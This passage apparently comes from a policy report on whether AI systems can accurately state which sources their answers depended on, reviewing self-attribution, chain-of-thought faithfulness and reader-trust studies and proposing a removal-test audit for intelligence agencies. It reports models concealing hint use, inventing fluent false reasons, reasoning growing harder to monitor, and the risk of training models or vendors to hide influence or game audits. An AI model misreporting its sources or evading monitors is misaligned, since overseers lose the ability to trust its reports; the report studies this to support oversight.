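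## Can an AI system say which source its answer depended on?

A removal test can take hundreds of runs, and only someone who controls the system can carry it out. It would be much simpler to ask the system which sources its answer depended on. A model's own statement of this is called *self-attribution*. When researchers compared such statements with removal tests, most leading models did little better than chance. Training makes small models much better at self-attribution, but their statements are still less reliable than the test.

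### Omissions and false attributions

Zhou and colleagues asked models short factual questions and added a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." In every prompt, they told the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or to write "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge.

They checked each line with the removal test described earlier. A suggestion is influential under this test if the model adopts it but gives the same answer in at most one of four repeats when the suggestion is removed.

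The line can be wrong in two ways. An *omission* leaves out information that influenced the answer, and a *false attribution* credits information that made no difference. For example, an analyst might suggest that the port will reopen within 30 days, and the model might agree. If the model would have said so anyway, its answer gives the analyst's view some independent support. If it only repeated the suggestion, its answer adds nothing. When the model credits the analyst in both cases, the false attribution in the first prevents the user from telling them apart.

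Most suggestions had no influence, so a model that always wrote "none" would be right most of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*, which gives both kinds of case equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases credited + share of non-influential cases not credited)

For example, GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent of the influential suggestions and correctly left out 77 percent of the non-influential ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66. A model that always writes "none" gets ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, the same as random guessing.

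### Results for eleven leading models

In October 2026 the researchers put 1,708 questions to eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
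| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

No model scored above 0.66. Nine of the eleven credited between 1 and 31 percent of the suggestions that influenced their answers. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, credited more but also made many false attributions. In a sample of cases where a suggestion influenced the answer but the final line credited nothing, the rest of the answer mentioned the influence at most 3 percent of the time.

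The same model can do well with one kind of source and badly with another. When the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, contained an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.96. GPT-5 never credited the key, though the key influenced its answer in only eight cases. An agency that tests self-attribution on user suggestions therefore learns little about how a system will handle other sources.

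### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning might reveal more than the answer itself. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, finding the cases where the model switches to that answer, and checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Some of the variation between studies may come from how researchers count a mention, since three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

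In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. These are the results for 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint, in percent:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4 | 55.4 |
| **Reasoning does not** | 0.5 | 11.8 |

In more than half of the cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not. This is partly because the questions were multiple choice, and the models with the lowest disclosure rates often answered with a single letter, which gives no reasons at all. Other cases are more worrying. One answer described a leaked answer key as "the given information", and another justified a wrong answer with a medical explanation that appeared nowhere in the model's reasoning.

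Asking a system for its reasons afterwards doesn't work well either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the reasoning of three open models, for example telling them to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The models usually left him out. When asked why, they disclosed the inserted motive in 14 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model, if it sounded reasonable, and in 1 to 18 percent if it was hatred of humans. When they didn't disclose it, they tended to invent a reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Inserted reasoning is artificial, but an analyst who questions a system about its judgment could get an equally fluent and irrelevant explanation.

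Models are more likely to disclose information they used when they had to work through it to use it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They gave the models simple hints, which stated the answer, and complex hints, which gave a rule for calculating it. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. When the hints were complex, most models followed them without saying so at close to the chance rate, apparently because they had to write out the calculation.

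By the same logic, a model could copy the 30-day date from S1's report without mentioning the report, but if it had to work out a date from the pace of repairs in the imagery, its written reasoning would be more likely to show that. Stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down. For example, most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely needed it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

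How often a model discloses what influenced its answer also depends on how the information reaches it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models the same text about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or as the output of a tool. When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention the decision to follow it if the text had come through the tool. An instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about the user's message. The study tested preferences rather than evidence, but agents also receive search results and reports through tools.

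*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may also mention a hint that had no influence. This is a good reason not to treat these rates as a measure of honesty, but it matters less for sourcing, because readers need a source's name to check it. Many readers also never see the reasoning. OpenAI shows users only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), and Google's programming interface returns a cryptographic signature instead of the text.

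### How CREDIT trains the statement

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method, CREDIT, that works on the line the user reads. It has four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model answers training questions, each with one piece of supplied information, and ends with an attribution line. The information is a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer.
2. **Measure.** The model answers each question four more times without the information, and the results show whether the information was influential.
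3. **Relabel.** Software replaces only the attribution line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise the line reads "none". The reasoning and the answer stay as they were.
4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on these corrected responses, with up to two non-influential examples for each influential one.

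No person has to label anything, because the model's own answers supply the labels. These are the results for user suggestions on 105 test questions, before and after training:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
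| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Two more training runs on Qwen3-8B gave 0.87 and 0.90. On the 1,708 questions used for the leading models, the four trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81, well above GPT-5.5's 0.66. But the leading models were given only an instruction, and nobody has published their scores after the same training.

Two controls suggest that the labels produced the improvement. When the researchers shuffled the attribution lines among the training examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so learning the format was not enough. An untrained model told to name only information that changed its answer scored 0.51, or 0.56 with stricter wording.

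A third comparison shows a real gain from training, but a smaller one than the headline figures imply. A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scored between 0.76 and 0.89 for the three main models. It does well because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them, but users can already see whether the answer matches. A fairer test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule scores 0.50 by definition. On those answers, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, and the three main models scored between 0.69 and 0.82 after training.

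### Why acknowledgment in the reasoning did not reach the answer

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with an earlier method, using the same examples but adding a sentence to the reasoning acknowledging that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. After this training, the model's reasoning scored 0.74, while its final line stayed at 0.50.

The training might have taught the model to write "none", because the examples kept the model's original final lines, and 59 percent of those in influential cases read "none". When the researchers repeated the training without those lines, the reasoning scored 0.73 and the final line still scored 0.50, which ruled out this explanation.

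The mechanism is unknown. Young suggests that it comes from how developers train reasoning models. Developers usually reward only a correct final answer, so a model can learn to use a hint in its reasoning and then leave the hint out of its answer. If so, training the reasoning would not change how the model writes its answers.

Other training studies fit this explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) taught two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models learned to do this but still left the word out of their explanations. When the researchers rewarded the explanations directly, the correlation between a word's influence on the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it reached 0.54 in one model and 0.40 in the other. The skill transferred only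 weakly between cases with inserted words and cases with suggested answers.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning of models with up to 235 billion parameters. The training made a monitor that read this reasoning more accurate by 35 percentage points, but the improvement did not extend to hints that argued against an answer. Models seem to learn to disclose the kinds of information covered in training, in the kind of text they were trained on, so a developer who wants an accurate statement for readers should train the model directly on writing that statement.

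Even with CREDIT, a model's final attribution line can contradict its reasoning, which often contains a draft of that line. After training, Qwen3-8B's final line contradicted the draft in 26 percent of the responses that contained a draft, up from 2 percent before training. In one example, the model was asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and a tag supplied with the question wrongly gave Fidel Castro as the verified answer. The model answered Castro and credited the tag in its draft, but its final line read "none".

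### Other kinds of source

CREDIT also helped with longer passages that the researchers had not written, taken from a benchmark that pairs science questions with passages arguing for a wrong answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited 98 percent of the passages that influenced its answer, but also 65 percent of those that did not. After training, it credited 86 to 92 percent of the influential passages and 21 to 38 percent of the others, depending on the training run. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

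The researchers then gave the models two conflicting sources, one right and one wrong. Training raised balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.67 to 0.79 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.61 to 0.77 for the DeepSeek model. But when the influential source was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models credited it only 8 to 9 percent of the time. An agency whose AI systems pass drafts to one another would need to fix this first.

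Training a model on too few kinds of source can make it worse at crediting other kinds. After Qwen3-8B was trained only on user suggestions, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Even training on all four kinds barely raised its score on notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63), which were not part of the training.

### Remaining errors and untested cases

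Across user suggestions and five other kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was wrong about what its answer depended on in 339 of 2,121 responses, or about one in six. There were 197 omissions and 142 false attributions, and annotators examined 50 of each. In 48 of the 50 false attributions, the model would have given the same answer without the information it credited. In 32 of the 50 omissions, it presented an answer taken from the information it was given as its own knowledge. For example, without a suggestion, it named Bobby Ewing as Patrick Duffy's character in *Dallas* all four times. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer but wrote "none" as its source.

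The model made more attribution errors when it was unsure. Among answers that agreed with information that had not influenced them, the false attribution rate was 16 percent if all four repeats gave the same answer and 40 percent if only three did. A model would often be unsure about intelligence questions.

All these tests used questions with short answers and at most three pieces of information, and the trained models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Nobody has tested CREDIT on a ten-page assessment with 40 sources, where each judgment would need its own statement. The method also can't label a source like the port imagery (S2), which points to no particular answer.

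A model trained this way would probably also miss the influence of duplicate sources, because removing one source at a time misses it. The model would learn from the labels to credit neither S3 nor S4, even though the press story they share matters.

### Trained statements and outside tests

The main advantage of a trained statement is that it comes with every answer and takes almost no extra computation. A removal test of two sources, with four repeats each, requires eight more answers, and the number grows with every source. A reader who receives a single response can't run the test. A statement can also describe that particular response, whereas a removal test describes what the system usually does. In two of the false attributions that annotators examined, the model's reasoning had in fact deferred to information that it usually didn't need.

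But the outside test is more accurate. Zhou and colleagues found that a single extra answer without the suggestion matched their four-repeat labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat inflated because the extra answer was one of the four. Still, when there is only one source to check, running the question once more without it seems more reliable than the best trained statement.

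A reader also can't tell a wrong statement from a right one. On the 1,708 questions, the trained Qwen3-8B credited 68 percent of influential suggestions and 10 percent of non-influential ones. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at those rates, and 250 of them depend on a suggestion:

| | Statement credits the suggestion | Statement reads "none" |
|---|---|---|
| **250 answers that depend on it** | 170 | 80 |
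| **750 answers that do not** | 75 | 675 |

The statement is right in 170 of 245 cases (69 percent) when it credits the suggestion, and wrong in 80 of 755 cases (11 percent) when it reads "none". An analyst could reasonably use the first result to decide which source to check, but a commander shouldn't accept a one-in-nine chance that a "none" omits a source the judgment depends on.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same labels to train a model to hide influence. An outside test would still work on such a model, because it compares the model's answers and doesn't rely on what the model writes about them.

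Relying only on outside tests would also leave most routine answers untested. For those answers, a trained statement seems better than nothing if readers know its error rates. For a judgment that someone may act on, the agency should run the removal test and include in it sources that the statement leaves out.

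## Do source notes change what readers do?

Source descriptors and removal tests are useful only if readers take them into account. Most of the research has studied members of the public using chatbots and search engines, not analysts or officials. These readers rarely open cited sources, and citations tend to raise their trust in an answer even when the citations are bad. But real, relevant sources can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers.

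### How often people open cited sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes at the top of the results page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

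The 1 percent figure covers only the first three sources in each summary. The researchers collected the pages in April, so some people may have seen a different summary in March. Many of the searches were presumably for trivial facts, such as a shop's opening hours, that people had little need to verify.

People also rarely check references when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time with every chatbot. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with the browsing data.

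If analysts and commanders behave at all similarly, most will never see a warning behind a link. This supports Directive 206's preference for putting source descriptors in the main text.

### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. The 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either web pages that a search engine found for that answer or pages taken at random from other people's questions.

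Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by only about 0.13 points, 0.27 less than valid ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their data support this only weakly. The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of roughly 0.11 for the difference behind this conclusion, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

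Participants hovered over citations to check the web address in 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10 percent. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. When they had checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations. This is a correlation, so seeing an irrelevant address may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

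A much larger experiment gives better evidence that bad citations raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI-generated answers to nine search questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They randomly added reference links to some people's answers, and made some of those links invalid or invented. Links raised both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and valid links had no measurable advantage over invalid ones. However, the effect of adding links was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions, which concerned inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI.

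Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI more clicked more often but spent less time on the results. In Ding's experiment, however, people who trusted an answer less were more likely to check it. An agency that logs how often its analysts open sources therefore shouldn't treat every click as a sign of careful checking.

### Citations and wrong answers

Higher trust is good if the answer is correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the study, 308 US adults were given difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and a fictional AI assistant answered each question, sometimes wrongly. Some answers included an explanation, some included three links to sources, and some had both or neither. The sources were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate.

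This table gives the percentage of cases in which participants submitted the assistant's answer as their own:

| Assistant's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8 | 76.9 |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2 | 79.9 |

Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. Intelligence reports nearly always explain their judgments, so the rows with explanations resemble them more closely. In those rows, sources lowered the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 6 points, but the share stayed above three quarters.

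Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong and had given sources, people who opened one reached the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they usually got the answer wrong in these cases, although the sources were mostly accurate.

Sources also made people more confident when the assistant was wrong. When it gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. A commander with good sources might therefore make fewer mistakes but be more confident in those they still made.

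A reader who opens a source can see if it contradicts the answer, but can't tell from the source whether the citation was post-rationalised, meaning that the system added it to support an answer it hadn't drawn from that source. Readers in these experiments weren't told which source an answer depended on, so the results don't show what readers would do with that information.

### What British officials wanted to know

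For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers, commissioned the study. The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election using invented output from an AI classifier.

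The 16 officials examined the AI output much more closely than they would normally examine other intelligence. They wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret, and they trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would use its output to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for serious action.

That is nearly the opposite of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. But the officials knew researchers were watching and the exercise was about AI. A busy analyst gets no such reminder, and the analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship missed the chatbot's error. Officials may also have become less wary since the exercise in January 2024. Hughes and colleagues expected them to ask for less assurance as AI became more familiar.

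Technical detail helped some officials but excluded others. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the system, and those with technical knowledge led the discussion. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to decide with any confidence. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a plain assessment that anyone can read, with technical annexes for those who ask. They also suggest short expert briefings before major decisions.

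Participants in the wider study generally thought that a final report need only mention that analysts had used AI. Some uses, such as a minor check on another source, might not need a mention. One participant worried that details about a tool could lead decision makers to give it *more* weight. The analyst would account for the system's limits in a single rating of statistical confidence, which would feed into the report's usual language of likelihood and confidence.

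A single rating is easy to read, but it can hide what the reader most needs. "Moderate confidence" could describe an estimate that rests on ten independent reports of middling quality, or one that rests on a single port official. If the report mentions that it relies on one source, a decision maker can, for example, ask for another source at the port. The name of the key source should probably be in the plain first layer, and the system's error rates can go in the annex.

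### The debate in Studies in Intelligence

In 2026, contributors to *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, debated how generative AI changes analysis. One worry is that a model influences analysts before they have anything to check, because its first draft frames the problem and suggests which explanations to consider. Its fluent, confident text can seem to come from someone who understands the subject, and an analyst with a deadline may accept it uncritically. Junior analysts may also miss out on the arguments with senior colleagues that used to teach them judgment.

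Kim's experiment fits part of this worry, since explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers. If the worry is right, a source note added at the end comes too late to help the analyst, although it may still help the reader. Proposed remedies include marking which parts of a product came from AI, recording the prompts, and consulting several models so that analysts don't all settle on the same view. Marking AI text would show whether a person or an AI wrote a judgment, but not which sources the judgment depends on.

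Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, is mainly concerned with speed. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, he argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Nobody intends this, and it seldom causes an immediate error, so an agency may not notice until the failures are widespread. He wants analysts to choose their analytic posture explicitly.

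His argument applies to source notes too. A platform could generate a neat source summary statement for every product, and managers could treat the statements as evidence of good tradecraft. Analysts would then have little reason to ask whether the judgment depended on the source named at the top. A claim about slow, invisible decline is hard to test, but because such a decline would produce no early errors, there is reason to sample products before anything goes wrong.

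In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin starts from the relationship between an analyst and a decision maker, and describes intelligence as delegation. Decision makers can't attend a foreign government's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate both the observing and the interpreting to an intelligence service.

On this view, a source note is part of the account the service owes to the people who delegated the work. An analyst who has an AI system read the reports and draft the judgment delegates the interpretation a second time. The decision maker still holds the analyst responsible, but the analyst may know little more than the decision maker about how the system reached its answer. A removal test would give the analyst something to report about that process.

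Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that advances in AI are increasing the pressure on agencies to radically change how they meet their customers' demands. He proposes a set of investments and policy changes that he calls "software-defined intelligence", and warns that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they realise it.

Officials can already ask a commercial chatbot a question and get a fluent answer with links in under a minute. If an agency's sourcing rules delay its answer by a day, some officials will probably use the chatbot's instead, and the rules won't have protected them. This is a good argument for automating source notes and saving the slower tests for judgments that someone may act on, but a weaker one for dropping the notes, because sourcing is one of the few advantages an agency has over a chatbot.

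### Which notes seem to help

The experiments give some direct evidence about how to display sources. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with help from an AI research assistant. They compared four displays: a list that opened on request, cards that appeared when the user hovered over a citation, a list at the end of each answer, and a sidebar that showed each source beside the sentence citing it. As citations became denser, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others on critical thinking and combining evidence. Hover cards made it easier to check a source without interrupting the work.

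Software scored the participants' critical thinking. The task also required everyone to cite at least four sources, so they had a reason to look at the sources, but a commander reading a brief does not. Still, putting a source next to the claim it supports seems better than leaving it at the end.

None of these studies compared a long list of sources with one sentence naming the key source. The case for the sentence is an inference from three findings. Readers rarely open sources, so a note has to inform people who don't click. In Ding's experiment, five citations did not clearly increase trust more than one did. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that how often chatbots cite sources does not predict how accurate they are, so the length of a list is a poor guide to quality.

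For the invented port estimate, the sentence could read:

> This estimate depends on one port official and one press story. Without either of them, the system usually does not predict a reopening within 30 days.

A reader can act on that without opening anything. The full list should stay below it for reviewers who need to trace a claim, and it may also prompt some checking. In Ding's experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation, though five links also give readers more chances to hover over one by accident.

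The sentence could also mislead readers. They might treat "a port official with direct access" as one more reason to believe the estimate because it sounds impressive, or they might discount the estimate too heavily. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting showing how confident the AI was in each part of its answer lowered trust, even when some of it marked high-confidence text. A frank note about a strong key source could also lower trust.

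## What would an enforceable standard require?

A sentence naming the key source helps a commander only if it is correct, and a commander has no way to check it. An enforceable standard must state what an AI system has to report about its sources, how an auditor tests those reports, and what happens to a system that fails. Several proposals since 2024 specify what systems should report, but none defines a test of whether a system's advice depends on the sources it names, or sets a pass mark.

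### Published proposals

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US intelligence analyst then at Harvard's Belfer Center, asked what a generative AI tool would have to do before an analyst could use it and still follow Directive 203. The paper covered two of the nine tradecraft standards, separating information from judgment and considering alternatives. The tool would have to mark exact quotations, separate facts from descriptions of them, and cite its documents so that the analyst could recreate the findings. For example, if a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way on a one-way street, the tool should list those acts before it calls the driving evasive, and should cite the source that links such driving to counter-surveillance.

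McMahon comes closest to a removal test in a footnote stating that a tool should be able to identify how a judgment would survive without key information. But McMahon relies on the tool's own report of this and suggests no way to check it. McMahon's proposed addition to Directive 203 requires the analyst to rely on independent judgment and be able to explain the reasoning and evidence. An analyst who had adopted an AI draft could meet that requirement by composing a good argument afterwards.

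*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) came out of workshops that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, held with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It proposes holding AI systems to Directives 203 and 206. Where a system's reasoning stays opaque, the report suggests that agencies treat the system as a source with a track record and have people check randomly selected inputs. For high-risk assessments, it recommends that agencies archive training data and settings so that they can test whether a system reaches the same decision again.

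An audit needs random checks of inputs and repeat runs, among other things. The checks show whether the documents were sound and the repeat runs show whether the answer is stable, but neither shows which document the answer depended on. Some workshop participants also expected AI tools to let authors check their own sourcing, so that agencies could cut layers of management review. That seems risky while AI citations are as unreliable as the published audits suggest.

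Several 2026 proposals in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, go further on record-keeping. A May opinion article proposed extending sourcing standards to an AI system's data inputs, its prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and building those standards into the tools. A June article proposed testing systems on mission-specific tasks, including for invented citations, and setting thresholds for pausing or removing a tool. This proposal comes closest to enforcement, though it gives no numbers for the thresholds. In July, another contributor suggested replacing the finished report with a searchable log of the analysis, so that readers could audit it themselves.

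IALEIA's *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from an association of law enforcement analysts, says AI-assisted work requires "data provenance, reproducibility, and auditability". It doesn't say how to conduct an audit, and following it is only "strongly encouraged".

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing describe how to verify a language model's compliance with Directive 203 as an open research question. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that research on open-source intelligence still largely lacks standard benchmarks, reproducible datasets and validation protocols, so there is little to borrow from that field.

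### Turning Directive 206 into checkable outputs

The standard in the following table is original to this report, and no agency has adopted or tried it. For each duty in Directive 206, it specifies an output that an AI system must produce and that an auditor could find to be wrong. It would apply to every key judgment that an AI system drafts.

| Duty in Directive 206 | What the AI system must output | What the auditor checks |
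|---|---|---|
| Citation where a judgment depends on a source | A link to the exact passage | The passage exists, supports the claim and is the most original version the system had |
| Source descriptor | The source report's own descriptor, copied by ordinary software, with any change flagged | The descriptor matches the report |
| Most important sources | Each key source, or family of related sources | Removal tests identify the same ones |
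| Conflicting sources | Every retrieved source that disagrees with the judgment, or "none found" | A person reading the same documents finds no others |
| Expertise used | How often the system reaches the judgment with no documents | Fresh runs without documents give a similar share |
| Retained record | The question, instructions, documents, model version, settings, draft and any notes the system wrote | Another person can rerun the system from the record |

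Directive 206 only encourages analysts to name their most important and conflicting sources, but the table requires both. The row on expertise also extends the directive by treating a model's parametric memory as the nearest equivalent of an expert's knowledge. A reader can ask an expert where a belief came from, but a model's memory has no author or date, so the reader needs to know at least how much a judgment relies on it.

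A standard for key sources can be enforced only if it defines "key" with a number. Here a source counts as key if removing it lowers the share of runs that reach the judgment by at least 20 percentage points. That threshold is a policy choice. A much lower one would fill the notes with minor sources, while a 30-point threshold would let a system omit a source that changes the answer in a quarter of its runs.

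Vendors could defeat the standard by undermining the retained record. In Directive 206, ODNI requires agencies to keep records of sources that may disappear, and a commercial model can disappear as easily as a web page. If the vendor retires version 4.1, an audit on version 4.2 tests a different system. A purchase contract should therefore require the vendor to keep each version available for at least a year and to let the agency choose which documents the model sees and turn off outside search.

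An article in Just Security goes much further, arguing that intelligence staff must understand the proprietary algorithms they rely on, including the training data. A vendor may refuse to disclose that information, but a removal test doesn't require it. If the vendor also refuses the three contract terms, an agency could still use the product to find documents, but not for key judgments.

Vendors should also have to announce changes. ODNI's Directive 505 requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice when it plans an AI change that could seriously harm another agency's work. A contract could require the same notice from vendors. A system's passing result should also expire when its model changes.

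### How the audit would work

1. **Sample.** After publication, the auditor picks AI-drafted judgments at random from the system's log, one per product. Judgments in one product share documents and probably errors, so 59 judgments from six products would provide less evidence than 59 from 59.
2. **Freeze.** The auditor restores the original question, instructions, documents, model version and settings. An agent that searches in many steps may search only this frozen collection.
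3. **Reproduce.** The auditor collects 20 answers with all the documents. If the judgment appears in only half of them, the auditor records it as unstable, which the reader should have been told.
4. **Group.** A person works out which documents share an origin.
5. **Remove.** The auditor withholds each source, then each family of related sources, then everything, and collects 20 answers each time.
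6. **Compare.** The auditor sets the results beside the key sources that the system named, and repeats any apparent error with fresh answers before counting it.

The analyst's question has to be kept exactly as typed, because its wording can influence the answer as much as a document does. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models and found that those most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion. It is therefore worth including 20 answers to a neutrally worded version of the question. If an analyst asked "Why will the port reopen within 30 days?" and the model no longer predicts this when the wording is neutral, the analyst's own expectation was a key source of the judgment.

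In the invented port example, suppose the system had named only S1, the port official, as key. The auditor calls a source key if the whole 95 percent range for its effect lies above 0.20, not key if the whole range lies below 0.20, and unresolved if the range includes 0.20.

| Withheld | Effect | 95 percent range | Finding | Named as key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, port official | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.88 | Key | Yes | Correct |
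| S2, imagery | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.38 | Unresolved | No | Not scored |
| S3, press report | 0.00 | −0.19 to 0.19 | Not key | No | Correct |
| S4, press report | 0.00 | −0.19 to 0.19 | Not key | No | Correct |
| S3 and S4, one press story | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Key | No | Omission |

The judgment fails the audit because the system left out the press story. An auditor who skipped the fourth step would have passed it.

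The auditor has to count omissions and false attributions separately. Otherwise a developer could tune a system to name every source it retrieved, which would eliminate omissions without informing the reader. Directive 206 warns against "exhaustive source listings". A system could also pass by writing judgments so vague that removing a source never changes them, such as "the outlook for the port remains uncertain". The auditor should publish the share of sampled judgments that were too vague to test and the share of results that were unresolved.

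The vendor could cheat less visibly by detecting hundreds of nearly identical questions and answering them with a more careful version of the model. An agency that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have this problem. Other agencies can reduce it somewhat by mixing the audit's questions into ordinary traffic. The sampling rule also limits cheating, because the system names its key sources before anyone picks the judgments to test.

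This audit tests the system's draft. If an analyst rewrote the judgment before publication, removing sources from the model's context can't show what the analyst relied on. The auditor should report how often analysts rewrote judgments, because drafts that are routinely rewritten are a poor guide to the published product.

### Sample size

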